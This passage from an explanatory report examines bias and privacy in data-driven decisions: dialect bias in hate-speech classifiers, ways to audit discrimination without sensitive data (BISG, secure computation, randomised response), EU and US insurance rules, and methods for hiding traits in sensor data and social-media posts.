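These errors matter little for choosing the worst-hit areas, but they can hide small ones. If 12 people move from one small district to another, the published count will be zero about 86% of the time at ε = 0.5. In a simulated epidemic in Afghanistan, decisions about restrictions matched those based on the original data 96–99% of the time for provinces, but only 72–91% of the time for the smaller districts. The simulations were also less precise when the disease started in Hirat, which had 3,733 outgoing trips a day, than when it started in Kabul, which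 had 18,602. Phone records already under-represent people who rarely use a phone, and these errors add to that problem.

The guarantee in these tests protects a single trip. The average person in the Afghan epidemic data made 14 trips between provinces in 305 days, so at ε = 0.5 per trip, their total privacy budget is 7. By the definition of differential privacy, this limits how much more an attacker can learn about someone to a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, not 7 as Kohli and colleagues write. For the week after the battle or the earthquake, the average budget was at most 1.44, which gives a factor of about 4.

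Protecting all of a person's trips reduces accuracy more. In province-level data from after the battle of Kunduz, it raised the undercount from 2–3% to 15–18% and lowered accuracy in choosing the three main areas from about 90% to 86%.

Differential privacy would not work for Novissi's ranking, because the programme had to base each decision on the applicant's own record.

### Dialect and abusive posts

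Moderation software can treat groups unequally because of how they write. Many Black Americans, and some other people, use a dialect called African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets often used to train such software. Paid annotators had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one and 100,000 in the other. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, trained a classifier on each collection and compared the errors on tweets in African American English with those on tweets in "white-aligned" English.

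| | Collection 1: African American English | Collection 1: white-aligned | Collection 2: African American English | Collection 2: white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled offensive (1) or abusive (2) | 46.3% | 9.0% | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Wrongly labelled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

In collection 1, the classifier was more accurate for African American English, so a check of accuracy parity alone would have missed the problem. The figures imply that annotators had labelled at least 87% of these tweets offensive, so a classifier that flagged almost all of them would usually agree with the annotators. The collection's creators had searched for terms from a hate-speech database, so it was not typical of what people post. But on a much broader sample of tweets, both classifiers were still more than twice as likely to label African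 American English offensive or abusive.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of the five datasets they tested.

The annotators' labels were part of the cause. Sap and colleagues asked new annotators whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. When annotators had no further information, 42.5% of answers were yes. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect and to 30.1% when they prompted annotators to consider the writer's likely race. Some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the result suggests that many original labels came from misunderstanding the dialect. If so, the table understates how many harmless tweets the classifiers flagged, because it treats those labels as correct.

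Newer language models still handle African American English worse than mainstream English. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score answers so that developers can train language models to give the ones people prefer. On average, these models were 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for texts in the dialect, and they often scored such texts lower than mainstream English versions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models that anyone can download. All of them tended to favor standard English continuations, even after text in the dialect. Grammatical features, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody", triggered this more than other features did.

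These tests measure which texts models prefer, so they don't show how often today's moderation tools wrongly remove posts. But a company that plans to moderate posts with a language model has good reason to test it on the dialect first.

### Why corrections need the writer's group

A platform has to know or guess which posts come from a group to find out whether a classifier flags that group's harmless posts more often. Methods for correcting this bias also tend to use that information. Sap and colleagues gave it to annotators. Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect abuse while relying less on signals of African American English, which first requires identifying those signals. In the 2026 study, shifting a language model's internal activity in a direction that represents the dialect improved dialect matching about twice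 as much as the best alternative tested.

This is hard to avoid because the same words can mean different things depending on who writes them. Some groups have reclaimed slurs that others still use to insult them, so deleting every clue about the writer would delete information the moderator needs.

A platform often needs to know only the dialect of a post, not the race of its writer. Sap and colleagues' dialect estimates had a correlation of just 0.21 with users identifying themselves as Black, so they are a poor guide to race. A developer can use dialect labels on a limited set of training posts without creating a racial profile of each user. Dialect may not be enough to judge reclaimed slurs, but guessing the writer's identity would add a privacy harm to the risk of a wrong decision.

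### When does more data help?

The effect of extra data depends mainly on what would happen without it. A lender usually refuses people it knows nothing about, so new data can hardly hurt them. A platform usually publishes a post unless something flags it, so a classifier can only hurt the writer. Any benefit goes to readers, who often include members of the same minorities because those groups are frequent targets of abuse.

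Extra data can also hurt people whom a lender used to accept. For most orders between €100 and €1,100, the German shop had accepted almost everyone. After it started checking both bureau scores and footprints, acceptance fell from 96.7% to 90.0%. The study can't show how much of this fall the footprint caused, but some customers probably lost credit partly because of their email provider or phone. In aid programmes with a fixed budget, every person the ranking adds also takes someone else's place.

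People who leave little data may fare much better in some systems than in others. About 14% of the shop's scored customers used a do-not-track setting, which hid their device and how they reached the site. They defaulted about as often as everyone else (0.88% compared with 0.94%), so the shop had little reason to penalise them. In Novissi, 27% of registrations had no matching phone records, probably because people had registered with new or rarely used SIM cards. Without those records, the model could not give them a poverty score, however poor they were.

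## Can discrimination be found and corrected without holding sensitive data?

Aiken and colleagues could check how Novissi's ranking treated ethnic and religious groups only because they knew which people belonged to which group. Most companies don't know this about their customers. The law may stop them from asking, and customers have good reason to fear a list of everyone's race or religion, which a company could leak, sell or use to discriminate. But without that information, neither a company nor a regulator inspecting its records can calculate a gap between groups, so rules that protect minorities from misuse of their data can also hide how a model treats them.

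Finding discrimination doesn't always require holding sensitive data about each person, because an auditor needs only a rate for each group and doesn't have to know any one person's group for certain.

### Asking volunteers

A company can ask some of its customers for their race or disability status, promise to use the answers only for an audit, and store them separately from the decision-making system. A modest sample is often enough. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B. With 500 volunteers from each group, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the survey would easily detect the 20-point difference. With 50 from each group, the standard error is about 10 points.

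Consent bias is harder to deal with than a small sample. Suppose 40% of group A answer the survey, whether they were approved or rejected. In group B, 40% of approved applicants answer but only 20% of rejected ones, who trust the lender less. The survey would then show a 57% approval rate for group B and a gap of 3 points between the groups. The lender can see that many rejected applicants didn't answer, but not which group they belonged to.

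### Guessing race from a name and an address

US law gives lenders a stark version of the dilemma. It forbids them to discriminate by race but generally also forbids them to record an applicant's race, except for mortgages, where they have to record it. Regulators have therefore estimated race from other data. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe the usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is

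P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all groups. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, which usually comes from census tables. P(g | r) is the share of all members of group r who live in that area.

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black residents of the country and 1 in every 10,000 white residents. Someone with that surname who lives there is Black with probability 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75%. An auditor can put this customer in the Black group, or count them in both groups, with a weight of 0.75 in the Black group and 0.25 in the white group. A newer version of the method also uses first names.

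The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on such estimates in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans and in several similar cases up to 2016. Critics questioned whether guesses about race could support penalties that large.

They had a point, because a method that is right about most people can still get the gap badly wrong. BISG assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated, although relatives often live near each other. More seriously, its errors can be related to the decisions under audit. For example, a town might have two districts of 100 people each. In the east, 80 residents are Black and everyone pays $1,200 for car insurance. In the west, 20 are Black and everyone pays $1,000. The table compares an auditor who knows everyone's race with one who mislabels a random fifth of each group and one who assigns everyone the majority race of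 their district.

| Auditor's information | Correct labels | Average "Black" premium | Average "white" premium | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 100% | $1,160 | $1,040 | $120 |
| Random errors | 80% | $1,136 | $1,064 | $72 |
| District majority | 80% | $1,200 | $1,000 | $200 |

Random errors mix the groups and shrink the measured gap. Errors that follow geography enlarge it here, because the auditor counts Black people in the cheap district as white and white people in the expensive district as Black.

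Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters, who state their own race when they register, to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP codes, and found that proxies for race could both overstate and understate racial gaps. In earlier research on lending, two studies of mortgages found that BISG exaggerated racial gaps, while later work found that proxies could also understate them. Other researchers calculate the range of gaps that the proxy data allows instead of a single figure. This reflects the uncertainty better but may not settle whether a company discriminates.

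BISG also reduces customers' privacy, since it is a form of attribute inference and they have no say in it. It does not help with disability or sexual orientation, because names and addresses reveal little about either.

### Letting someone else hold the traits

Customers could instead give their traits to an outside body that both they and the company trust. The company sends this body its decisions and gets back only the approval rate for each group, without being told any customer's race. The outside body still holds a sensitive list that someone could steal. Its answers can also reveal a customer's race, because the company can compare two counts that differ by one customer, as in the sickle cell example. The outside body therefore has to restrict the questions or add noise to the answers.

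*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that doesn't need a single trusted holder. Each customer splits her trait into two random-looking numbers and sends one to the company and the other to a regulator. Suppose the trait is 1 if a customer belongs to a minority and 0 if she doesn't. Her phone sends the company a random number from 0 to 99, then sends the regulator a number chosen so that their sum ends in 01 if her trait is 1 and 00 if it is 0.

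| Customer's trait | Company's number | Regulator's number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 64 |
| 0 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Last two digits of the total | 24 | 78 |

Neither column alone contains any information about the traits. But 24 + 78 = 102, and the last two digits of the sum show that two of the three customers belong to the minority. To count the approved minority customers, the company and the regulator add up only the approved customers' numbers.

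More complicated calculations work the same way but take more exchanges between the company and the regulator. Kilbertus and colleagues showed that the two can use this kind of encrypted computation to check whether a model is fair and to train one that meets a fairness constraint. The regulator can later verify that a particular decision came from the model it approved. The protection fails if the company and the regulator pool their numbers. Encryption protects only the calculation. A published count can still expose someone by subtraction, and customers may still refuse to take part.

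### Randomised answers

With randomised response, customers don't need to trust anyone, because each phone adds noise to the trait before sending it. At ε = ln 3 it reports the true group with probability 3/4. Return to the lender that approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and suppose the groups are equally large. Of the people who report A, three-quarters really belong to A. Their approval rate is

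0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%,

and the rate for people who report B is 45%. The noise has halved the visible gap from 20 points to 10. Since the auditor knows how often the phones tell the truth, she can undo this by dividing the gap by 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, which restores the 20 points.

She couldn't correct BISG's errors so easily because errors in guessed race, unlike a coin toss, often depend on where people live or whether the lender approved them.

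The correction also doubles the random error. With 1,000 people in each reported group, the standard error rises from about 2.2 points to 4.5, so the auditor needs about four times as many people to match the precision of true answers. At ε = 0.1, she would need roughly 400 times as many.

The distortion is worse when one group is small. If group B makes up only 10% of applicants, three-quarters of the people who report B actually belong to A. The reported approval rates are then 59.3% and 55%, so the 20-point gap looks like 4.3 points. The auditor can still recover the true gap on average, but she has to multiply the visible gap by almost five, which multiplies its random error by the same amount. A large bank may have enough applicants to get a useful estimate anyway, but a small lender with a few dozen minority applicants would learn almost nothing.

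### Fair insurance prices from noisy traits

An insurer may want to correct its prices as well as measure a gap. To calculate a discrimination-free price, it must estimate the expected loss in each group, which normally requires knowing who belongs to each group. Zhang, Liu and Shi show in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* how to estimate these losses from randomised answers. The insurer sends a trusted third party its claims and the variables it may use for pricing. The third party, which holds only the randomised answers, fits a separate model for each group and returns the prices.

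If it fitted the women's model to everyone who reported being a woman, the model would partly learn from men. Zhang, Liu and Shi avoid this by giving some records negative weight. When phones tell the truth three-quarters of the time, a record that reports "woman" counts 1.5 times in the women's model and −0.5 times in the men's. A woman's record therefore counts, on average,

- 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 1 in the women's model
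- 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0 in the men's model.

The misreported records cancel out, but only on average, so the method needs plenty of data.

Zhang, Liu and Shi simulated 5,000 policyholders whose answers were true 90%, 80% or 70% of the time. The estimated losses became slightly less accurate as the rate fell from 90% to 80% and clearly worse from 80% to 70%, so they advise against heavy noise. But lighter noise protects privacy less. At 90%, an observer who thought a customer equally likely to be a man or a woman could be 90% sure of the customer's sex after seeing the noisy answer.

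They also tested the method on 1,338 simulated US health insurance records from a textbook, with sex as the protected trait. Errors again generally grew with the noise, but they grew less when a neural network first condensed the other variables into features that predict costs. The tests measure how accurately the models predict costs, but not how much of the price difference caused by proxies the method removed.

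Often nobody knows how noisy the recorded traits are, for instance because some customers lied. Zhang, Liu and Shi then estimate the noise from people whose other data leaves no doubt about their trait. If people who are certainly women report "woman" 80% of the time, the answers are probably 80% reliable. But this works only if other data already reveals some people's traits, which the noise is meant to prevent.

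Mistakes in this estimate can greatly distort the corrected gap. Suppose the answers are 70% reliable, which shrinks a 20-point gap between equally large groups to a measured gap of 8 points. An auditor who assumes 77% reliability would correct the measured gap to 15 points, while one who assumes 63% would correct it to 31. Zhang, Liu and Shi likewise found that underestimating reliability did more damage than overestimating it. On the health insurance records, their method underestimated reliability at all three noise levels. They suggest choosing a higher estimate, but an insurer that does so will leave some of the discrimination in place.

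### Audits at Airbnb and LinkedIn

Large platforms have combined several of these methods. In 2020, Airbnb began Project Lighthouse with the civil rights group Color of Change to find out whether hosts turned guests away because of race. An outside partner judged guests' perceived race from their first names and photos without seeing their bookings. Airbnb also altered the data to make it hard to link a race to an individual, and let users opt out.

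In 2021, guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of their attempts to book, compared with 91.4% for guests perceived as Black. This gap of 2.7 points means that attempts by guests perceived as Black failed 46% more often.

Perceived race was the right thing to measure here, since a host who discriminates reacts to a name and a face. It would be less suitable for auditing a pricing model that doesn't use photos but does use data shaped by a person's actual background, such as where their family lives.

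In 2024, LinkedIn's researchers described a system for its US members. It combines BISG with the answers of members who chose to report their race, uses encrypted computation to keep the race estimates apart from other data, and adds differentially private noise to the results. The volunteers' answers make the estimates more reliable by showing where BISG goes wrong. In the town with two districts, even a few dozen honest answers from each would reveal that a fifth of the residents did not belong to the majority. But if the people who answer differ from those who don't, the corrected estimate will be biased.

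### Correcting models without group labels

Some researchers try to make models fairer without any information about groups. Their methods usually look for examples that a model handles badly and give those examples more influence in training. One such method, adversarial reweighting, trains a second model to find the kinds of input on which the first makes the most errors, then gives those inputs more weight.

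Roy, Sharma and Salekin (2026), in *Ethical Fairness without Demographics in Human-Centered AI*, developed a more elaborate method, Flare, for wearable and medical sensors. It works in three steps:

1. Flare trains a model with a penalty for being too sensitive to small changes in its parameters, since people near the dividing line between two predictions tend to get unstable results.
2. It sorts the recordings into clusters by their features, the model's error and this sensitivity.
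3. It fine-tunes a copy of the model for each cluster, with a penalty if the copy does worse than the original. From time to time it averages the copies, and a cluster adopts the average only if that improves its own results.

The researchers used traits such as sex and age only to evaluate the finished models. The table shows F1 scores averaged over men and women, and how much Flare reduced the spread between the sexes, measured as the standard deviation of their scores.

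| Task | People | Ordinary model | Adversarial reweighting | Flare | Spread reduced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting high blood sugar | 11 | 64.8% | 70.7% | 72.7% | 3.04 points |
| Detecting stress | 76 | 86.9% | 87.6% | 89.5% | 0.06 points |
| Predicting mood | 85 | 59.7% | 62.7% | 63.4% | 0.04 points |

Flare had the best score on every task, but on two of the three it left the difference between the sexes almost unchanged. It mostly made the models more accurate for everyone, which is useful and better than achieving equality by making a model worse, as happened in some of the FairTune tests. The spread between age groups fell more, by 15.4 points for blood sugar and 9.0 for mood. However, the blood sugar data covers 11 people, so an age group may contain only one or two.

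There are also reasons to doubt the exact figures. Roy and colleagues write that they chose the starting model by its results on the test data, which tends to inflate the scores. Some numbers are impossible under the paper's own definitions. When the researchers divided the mood participants by a measure of depression, they reported a smallest subgroup improvement of 2.92 points but an average improvement of 0.85. For ethnicity, one table gives Flare's smallest improvement as zero and another as 5.22 points. A later version of *Ethical Fairness without Demographics in Human-Centered AI* adds a fourth dataset and again reports gains over competing methods.

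Even with perfect data, a safeguard that protects clusters doesn't necessarily protect groups. Suppose each of two clusters contains 80 recordings from group A and 20 from group B, and the model is 80% accurate for both groups. Fine-tuning raises accuracy to 90% for A and lowers it to 60% for B. Accuracy in each cluster rises from 80% to 84%, so the safeguard detects no harm even though group B's error rate has doubled.

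Methods that look for errors also depend on the recorded outcomes being right. In the first of Sap and colleagues' tweet collections, the classifier was more accurate on African American English, so a method that searched for high error rates would not have helped the people whose harmless posts the classifier flagged.

An audit can also mislead when it has data on only some traits. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) used US census survey data to show that a common correction can narrow the reported gap for one trait while shifting harm to people with a combination of traits, such as older women. So although a company can train a model without group labels, it still needs labels for at least a sample of people to check whether the model is fair.

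### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include data revealing ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. Guessing someone's ethnicity from their name doesn't get around the ban, because the guess is itself data about ethnic origin. Sex and age are not special categories, so auditing for sex or age discrimination is legally easier.

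The ban has exceptions. People can give explicit consent, which allows surveys of volunteers. EU or national law can also permit the use of such data for a substantial public interest. The EU has now done this for finding and correcting bias through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which inserted Article 4a into the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, with effect from July 27, 2026.

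Article 4a replaced Article 10(5), which covered far fewer organisations. A provider develops an AI system or has it developed, and a deployer uses it. High-risk systems include those for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance, but not car insurance.

| Organisation | Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Covered | Covered |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Not covered | Covered |
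| Providers and deployers of other AI systems and models | Not covered | Covered |

Article 10(5) never took effect. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, and the new regulation deleted it six days earlier.

An organisation may use special categories of data under Article 4a only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
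- The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It strictly controls and documents access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

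An insurer that relies on Article 4a cannot simply hand its customers' ethnicity to an outside auditor, because of the ban on access by others. The third party in Zhang, Liu and Shi's method would probably have to collect the traits itself on another legal basis, such as consent. The deletion rule could also make it hard to monitor a model over time. If an insurer corrects its model, deletes the data and retrains a year later, it may have to collect the traits again to check whether the bias has returned.

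Article 4a allows most organisations to check for bias but doesn't require them to. A car insurer, for example, may now check whether its prices disadvantage an ethnic group. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but the EU has postponed that obligation to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The EU's data protection authorities had commented on the original proposal in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted that January. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, they supported extending access beyond providers of high-risk systems but insisted that exceptions to the ban remain strictly limited to prevent abuse. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that they wanted to allow such processing only where the risk of harm from bias was serious enough. Their worry is understandable, because almost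 any company that uses AI could say it was looking for bias and start collecting data on its customers' religion or health.

The case for wider access to sensitive data is that systems outside the high-risk category can also be biased. In the preamble to the regulation, the European Union gives the example of scoring tools for permits and licences, which can keep some groups from public services. It adds that bias can come from how a deployer uses a system, which the provider may never see.

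The final text partly reflects the authorities' position. It requires strict necessity and covers only biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Much will depend on how regulators interpret the condition that other data would not be effective. A bank with millions of customers may be able to measure a gap with heavily randomised answers, while a lender with a few hundred could argue that only true answers would be effective.

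### Colorado and New York

European law focuses on when an organisation may hold data about sensitive traits. In the US, Colorado and New York focus instead on making insurers test for discrimination, and they accept that insurers will often have to guess these traits.

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits. In 2023, the state's insurance regulator drafted testing rules for life insurers. Insurers would have to estimate applicants' race with the version of BISG that includes first names, then compare approval rates and premiums. A statistically significant difference of at least 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would trigger further tests to find the variables responsible. Xin and colleagues still described the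 rules as a draft in 2026.

New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, from 2024, gives insurers more discretion. It lists several statistical measures and lets insurers choose suitable ones. An insurer that finds a disproportionate effect on a protected group should ask whether there is a legitimate reason for it and, if so, whether a less discriminatory method would serve the same purpose. Insurers don't have to collect data on protected traits, but may use data they already have or can reasonably infer.

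Colorado's approach makes insurers easier to compare, but a fixed threshold is risky when the test relies on guessed race. If errors shrink gaps as much as the random errors did in the town with two districts, a real difference of 7 points in approvals would appear as 4.2, and the insurer would avoid further tests. If errors enlarge gaps as much as the geographic errors did, a real difference of 3 points would appear as 5 and could trigger further tests. New York sets no fixed threshold, but its flexibility lets an insurer choose the measure that makes its gap look smallest.

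## Can protected traits be removed from data before it is used?

A company could transform the whole record before anyone uses it, so that nothing in it can be used to infer a protected trait, instead of only testing for discrimination afterwards, as Colorado and New York expect insurers to do. If this works completely, the record keeps the trait private, and decisions that use only that record satisfy demographic parity.

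### One condition for privacy and parity

When a record X is transformed into Y to remove a protected trait S, the mutual information I(Y;S) measures, in bits, how much Y reveals about S. It is zero only if every possible value of Y makes up the same share of records in each group defined by S. Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund (2024), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness*, point out that privacy researchers call this condition perfect privacy, while fairness researchers call it perfect demographic parity.

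Suppose 20% of customers have a disability. If I(Y;S) = 0, then 20% of the customers with any given value of Y also have a disability, so someone who sees a customer's Y learns nothing about whether she is disabled.

The argument for parity is just as short. Suppose a lender approves people with record y with probability a(y). The approval rate in group s is

Σ a(y) × P(y | s),

where the sum runs over all possible records. Since P(y | s) is the same in every group, the approval rate is too. Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, prove this with the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on Y can add information about S that Y lacks. The result therefore covers any later decision, including one that nobody had planned when they transformed the data.

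It covers only decisions that use Y alone, though. A lender that combines Y with a postcode may reintroduce information about the trait. Even two records that each reveal nothing about a trait can reveal it when combined, like the company's and the regulator's numbers in *Blind Justice*.

### Training a filter against an adversary

Nobody can list by hand every detail of a walk that depends on sex, so researchers train neural networks to find them. Boutet, Frindel and colleagues (2020), in *DySan*, use three networks for a fitness app that should recognise activities but not sex. An encoder transforms the motion data, a predictor tries to recognise the activity from the result, and an adversary tries to recognise the person's sex. Training works as follows:

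1. The researchers collect recordings from volunteers whose sex and activity they know.
2. They hold the predictor and the adversary fixed and adjust the encoder. Its score improves if the predictor succeeds, the adversary fails and the transformed signal stays close to the original.
3. They hold the encoder fixed and retrain the predictor and the adversary on its latest output.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the networks stop improving.

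Without step 3, the encoder could learn the weaknesses of one fixed adversary. The other goals in step 2 are needed because the encoder could otherwise defeat any adversary by producing random noise.

Kairouz and colleagues don't name a task in advance. They only limit how much the encoder g may change the data while it competes with an adversary h:

min over g, max over h: −E[loss(h(g(X)), S)], subject to E[d(g(X), X)] ≤ D.

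The adversary is trained to minimise its loss in guessing S, while the encoder is trained to maximise that loss. The function d measures how far the transformed record is from the original, and D is the maximum average distance allowed. On artificial data, the researchers could calculate the best possible attack, and their trained encoder came within about 0.7 percentage points of the best possible defence. For real sensor data, nobody knows the best attack, so researchers can test only the attacks they think of.

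### Hiding identity and sex in motion data

Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues (2019), in *Mobile Sensor Data Anonymization*, trained an "anonymizing autoencoder" to hide the identity of the person moving. Their dataset, MotionSense, comes from 24 people who walked, jogged and used stairs with an iPhone in a front pocket. DySan's encoder was also trained on MotionSense, but it hides people's sex instead of their identity.

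*Anonymizing Sensor Data on the Edge* (Hajihassani, Ardakanian and Khazaei, 2020) describes a method that uses no adversary. A program on a small device close to the sensor predicts the person's activity and sex, then compresses a few seconds of movement into a short list of numbers. If it predicts a woman walking, it subtracts the average list for women walking and adds the average for men walking. It then turns the list back into a motion signal, which existing apps can read. The researchers tested the method on data from 37 people in another dataset, MobiAct.

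| Method | Hidden information | Attacker's accuracy before | Attacker's accuracy after | Activity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymizing autoencoder | Which of 24 people | 96.20% | 6.98% | 92.5% before, 92.9% after |
| DySan | Sex | 98% | 57% | 95% before, 92% after |
| Edge method on MobiAct | Sex | 95.52% | 21.16% | About 5 points lower |

The average loss of accuracy is small, but some individual losses are larger. The edge method barely affected the recognition of standing, while accuracy for walking fell from 98.0% to 87.6%. DySan's best results depend on the phone being given the true activity when it chooses among 36 versions of the filter. When the phone had to predict the activity instead, sex inference on MotionSense was still 57%, but activity recognition dropped to 75%. On MobiAct, which was not used to train DySan, prediction worked better and activity recognition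 fell by only 5 points.

Hiding identity doesn't necessarily hide sex. MotionSense covers 14 men and 10 women. An attacker who could tell only a person's sex and guessed at random among people of that sex would name the right person 8.3% of the time. With the autoencoder's 6.98% identification rate, the data could therefore still reveal sex fairly well, which would allow a decision to treat men and women differently.

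### Why the target is chance

An attacker who notices that her two-way guesses are right only 21% of the time can reverse every guess and be right 79% of the time.

Reversed data is no fairer either. Suppose an insurer charges more when a record looks male, and the edge method's error rate is the same for both sexes. About 79% of women and 21% of men would pay the surcharge. It would now fall mainly on women, and the discrimination would be almost as strong as under a rule that targets men directly with 79% accuracy. Both privacy and demographic parity require the attacker's accuracy to be at chance level, so zero accuracy would be as bad as 100%.

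Hajihassani and colleagues therefore also tried a random version, which switches the apparent sex of each short recording with probability one half. An attacker trained only on raw data would then be right about 58% of the time, the average of 95.5% for unswitched recordings and 21.2% for switched ones.

A better attacker would learn from transformed data. She can run recordings of people whose sex she knows through the same filter and train a new model on the output. Hajihassani and colleagues simulated this on MotionSense by giving the attacker a fifth of the transformed training data with the correct labels. She then identified sex with

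- 98.8% accuracy against the fixed switch
- 93.7% against an anonymizing autoencoder
- 77.2% against the random switch.

The random switch helps, but 77% is still far from chance, probably because switched recordings don't look exactly like real ones. The test also weakens the evidence for the original autoencoder, because Malekzadeh and colleagues measured their 6.98% with an attacker trained only on raw data.

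Even if an attacker can guess a protected trait no better than chance, that doesn't prove the trait is gone from the data. Suppose a transformed record can take only two values, and 66 of 100 people are men.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Value a | 40 | 10 |
| Value b | 26 | 24 |

Men are the majority among people with either value, so the attacker does best by always guessing "man". She is right 66% of the time, the same as she would be without the data. But a lender that approves everyone with value a would accept 61% of the men and 29% of the women.

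DySan's adversary avoids this problem during training because its score averages the error rates for men and women. But the 57% on MotionSense is an ordinary accuracy. If all 24 people contributed equal amounts of data, always guessing "man" would be right 58% of the time, so we can't infer much from the 57% about how much information remains.

These tests also score each recording of about 2.5 seconds separately. An app may collect hours of data, and a filter that looks safe on single recordings may not be safe over a day, because an attacker can combine her guesses. Suppose she is right on 57% of recordings for each sex. If her errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 recordings, about four minutes of movement, would be right 92% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because one person's recordings resemble each other.

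### A stricter test

Fujimoto, Nakamura and Arakawa (2025), in *C-AAE*, set two criteria for hiding identity: activity recognition must fall by no more than 5 points, and no attacker may identify people better than chance. Their method adds a compression step to the anonymizing autoencoder that stores rounded differences between successive values. This obscures personal quirks and reduces data volume by about 75%.

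On MotionSense, with sitting and standing included this time, the attacker's F1 score for identifying people was 53.2% without protection, 25.9% with the autoencoder alone and 7.3% with C-AAE. C-AAE met the first criterion, since activity recognition fell only from 90.3% to 87.4%, but failed the second because 7.3% is still above the 4.2% expected by chance among 24 people.

The second dataset, PAMAP2, covers nine people doing 12 activities with sensors on the hand, chest and ankle. C-AAE met both criteria against a neural network for the ankle sensor alone and for the chest and ankle sensors together, but not for the other five combinations. It never reduced the F1 scores of three simpler methods, which used statistics such as the mean and maximum of each recording, to chance level, so a filter that works against a neural network can still fail against simpler methods. With all three sensors,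 one of these methods still had an F1 score of 32.3%, compared with a chance level of 11.1%.

C-AAE is still much better than adding noise to all the data. When Fujimoto and colleagues added enough Laplace noise to MotionSense to reduce identification to chance, activity recognition fell to 23%.

### Rewriting posts

Earlier methods for text, such as adding noise (Lyu and colleagues) and adversarial training (Xia and colleagues), mostly changed the numbers a model computes from a post, not the post itself. This can make that model's decisions fairer, but protecting users from other people who read the post requires changing its words.

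*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that rewrites posts before users publish them. TRACE finds the words a language model weights most heavily when it infers a trait. It then prompts a model to explain the inference step by step and rewrite the passages that revealed the trait, and repeats the process. On synthetic Reddit-style comments, this cut GPT-4o's average accuracy across traits from 71% to 27–28%.

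Stronger models recovered more from text that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. The small model Llama 2 7B was right 22.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 33.9% of the time. Posts stay online, so an attacker can return to them later with a better model.

*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentAnony, a method meant to preserve more of what the writer wanted to say. It infers the purpose of a post, then removes clues that don't serve that purpose. The table gives the two methods' results for four traits. The results show which traits are hard to hide, but they can't show which method is better because the datasets and attackers differ.

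| Trait | Before TRACE | After TRACE | Before IntentAnony | After IntentAnony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 73.6% | 6.9% | 59.3% | 9.8% |
| Occupation | 51.1% | 17.0% | 57.4% | 20.4% |
| Gender | 79.3% | 52.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| Income | 51.3% | 41.3% | 73.6% | 74.5% |

A few place names can reveal a location, and a rewriter can replace them. Clues to gender and income are probably spread through the topics and style of a whole post. TRACE left gender inference at 52.8%, which may be close to chance, but the attacker in that test was Llama 2 13B, an old and fairly weak model. On a second dataset, IntentAnony left gender inference at 78%, and two rewriting methods from 2025 left it at 71–78% across both datasets. Rewriting therefore seems to work best for location, while gender and income, which could affect a price or a loan, can mostly still be inferred.

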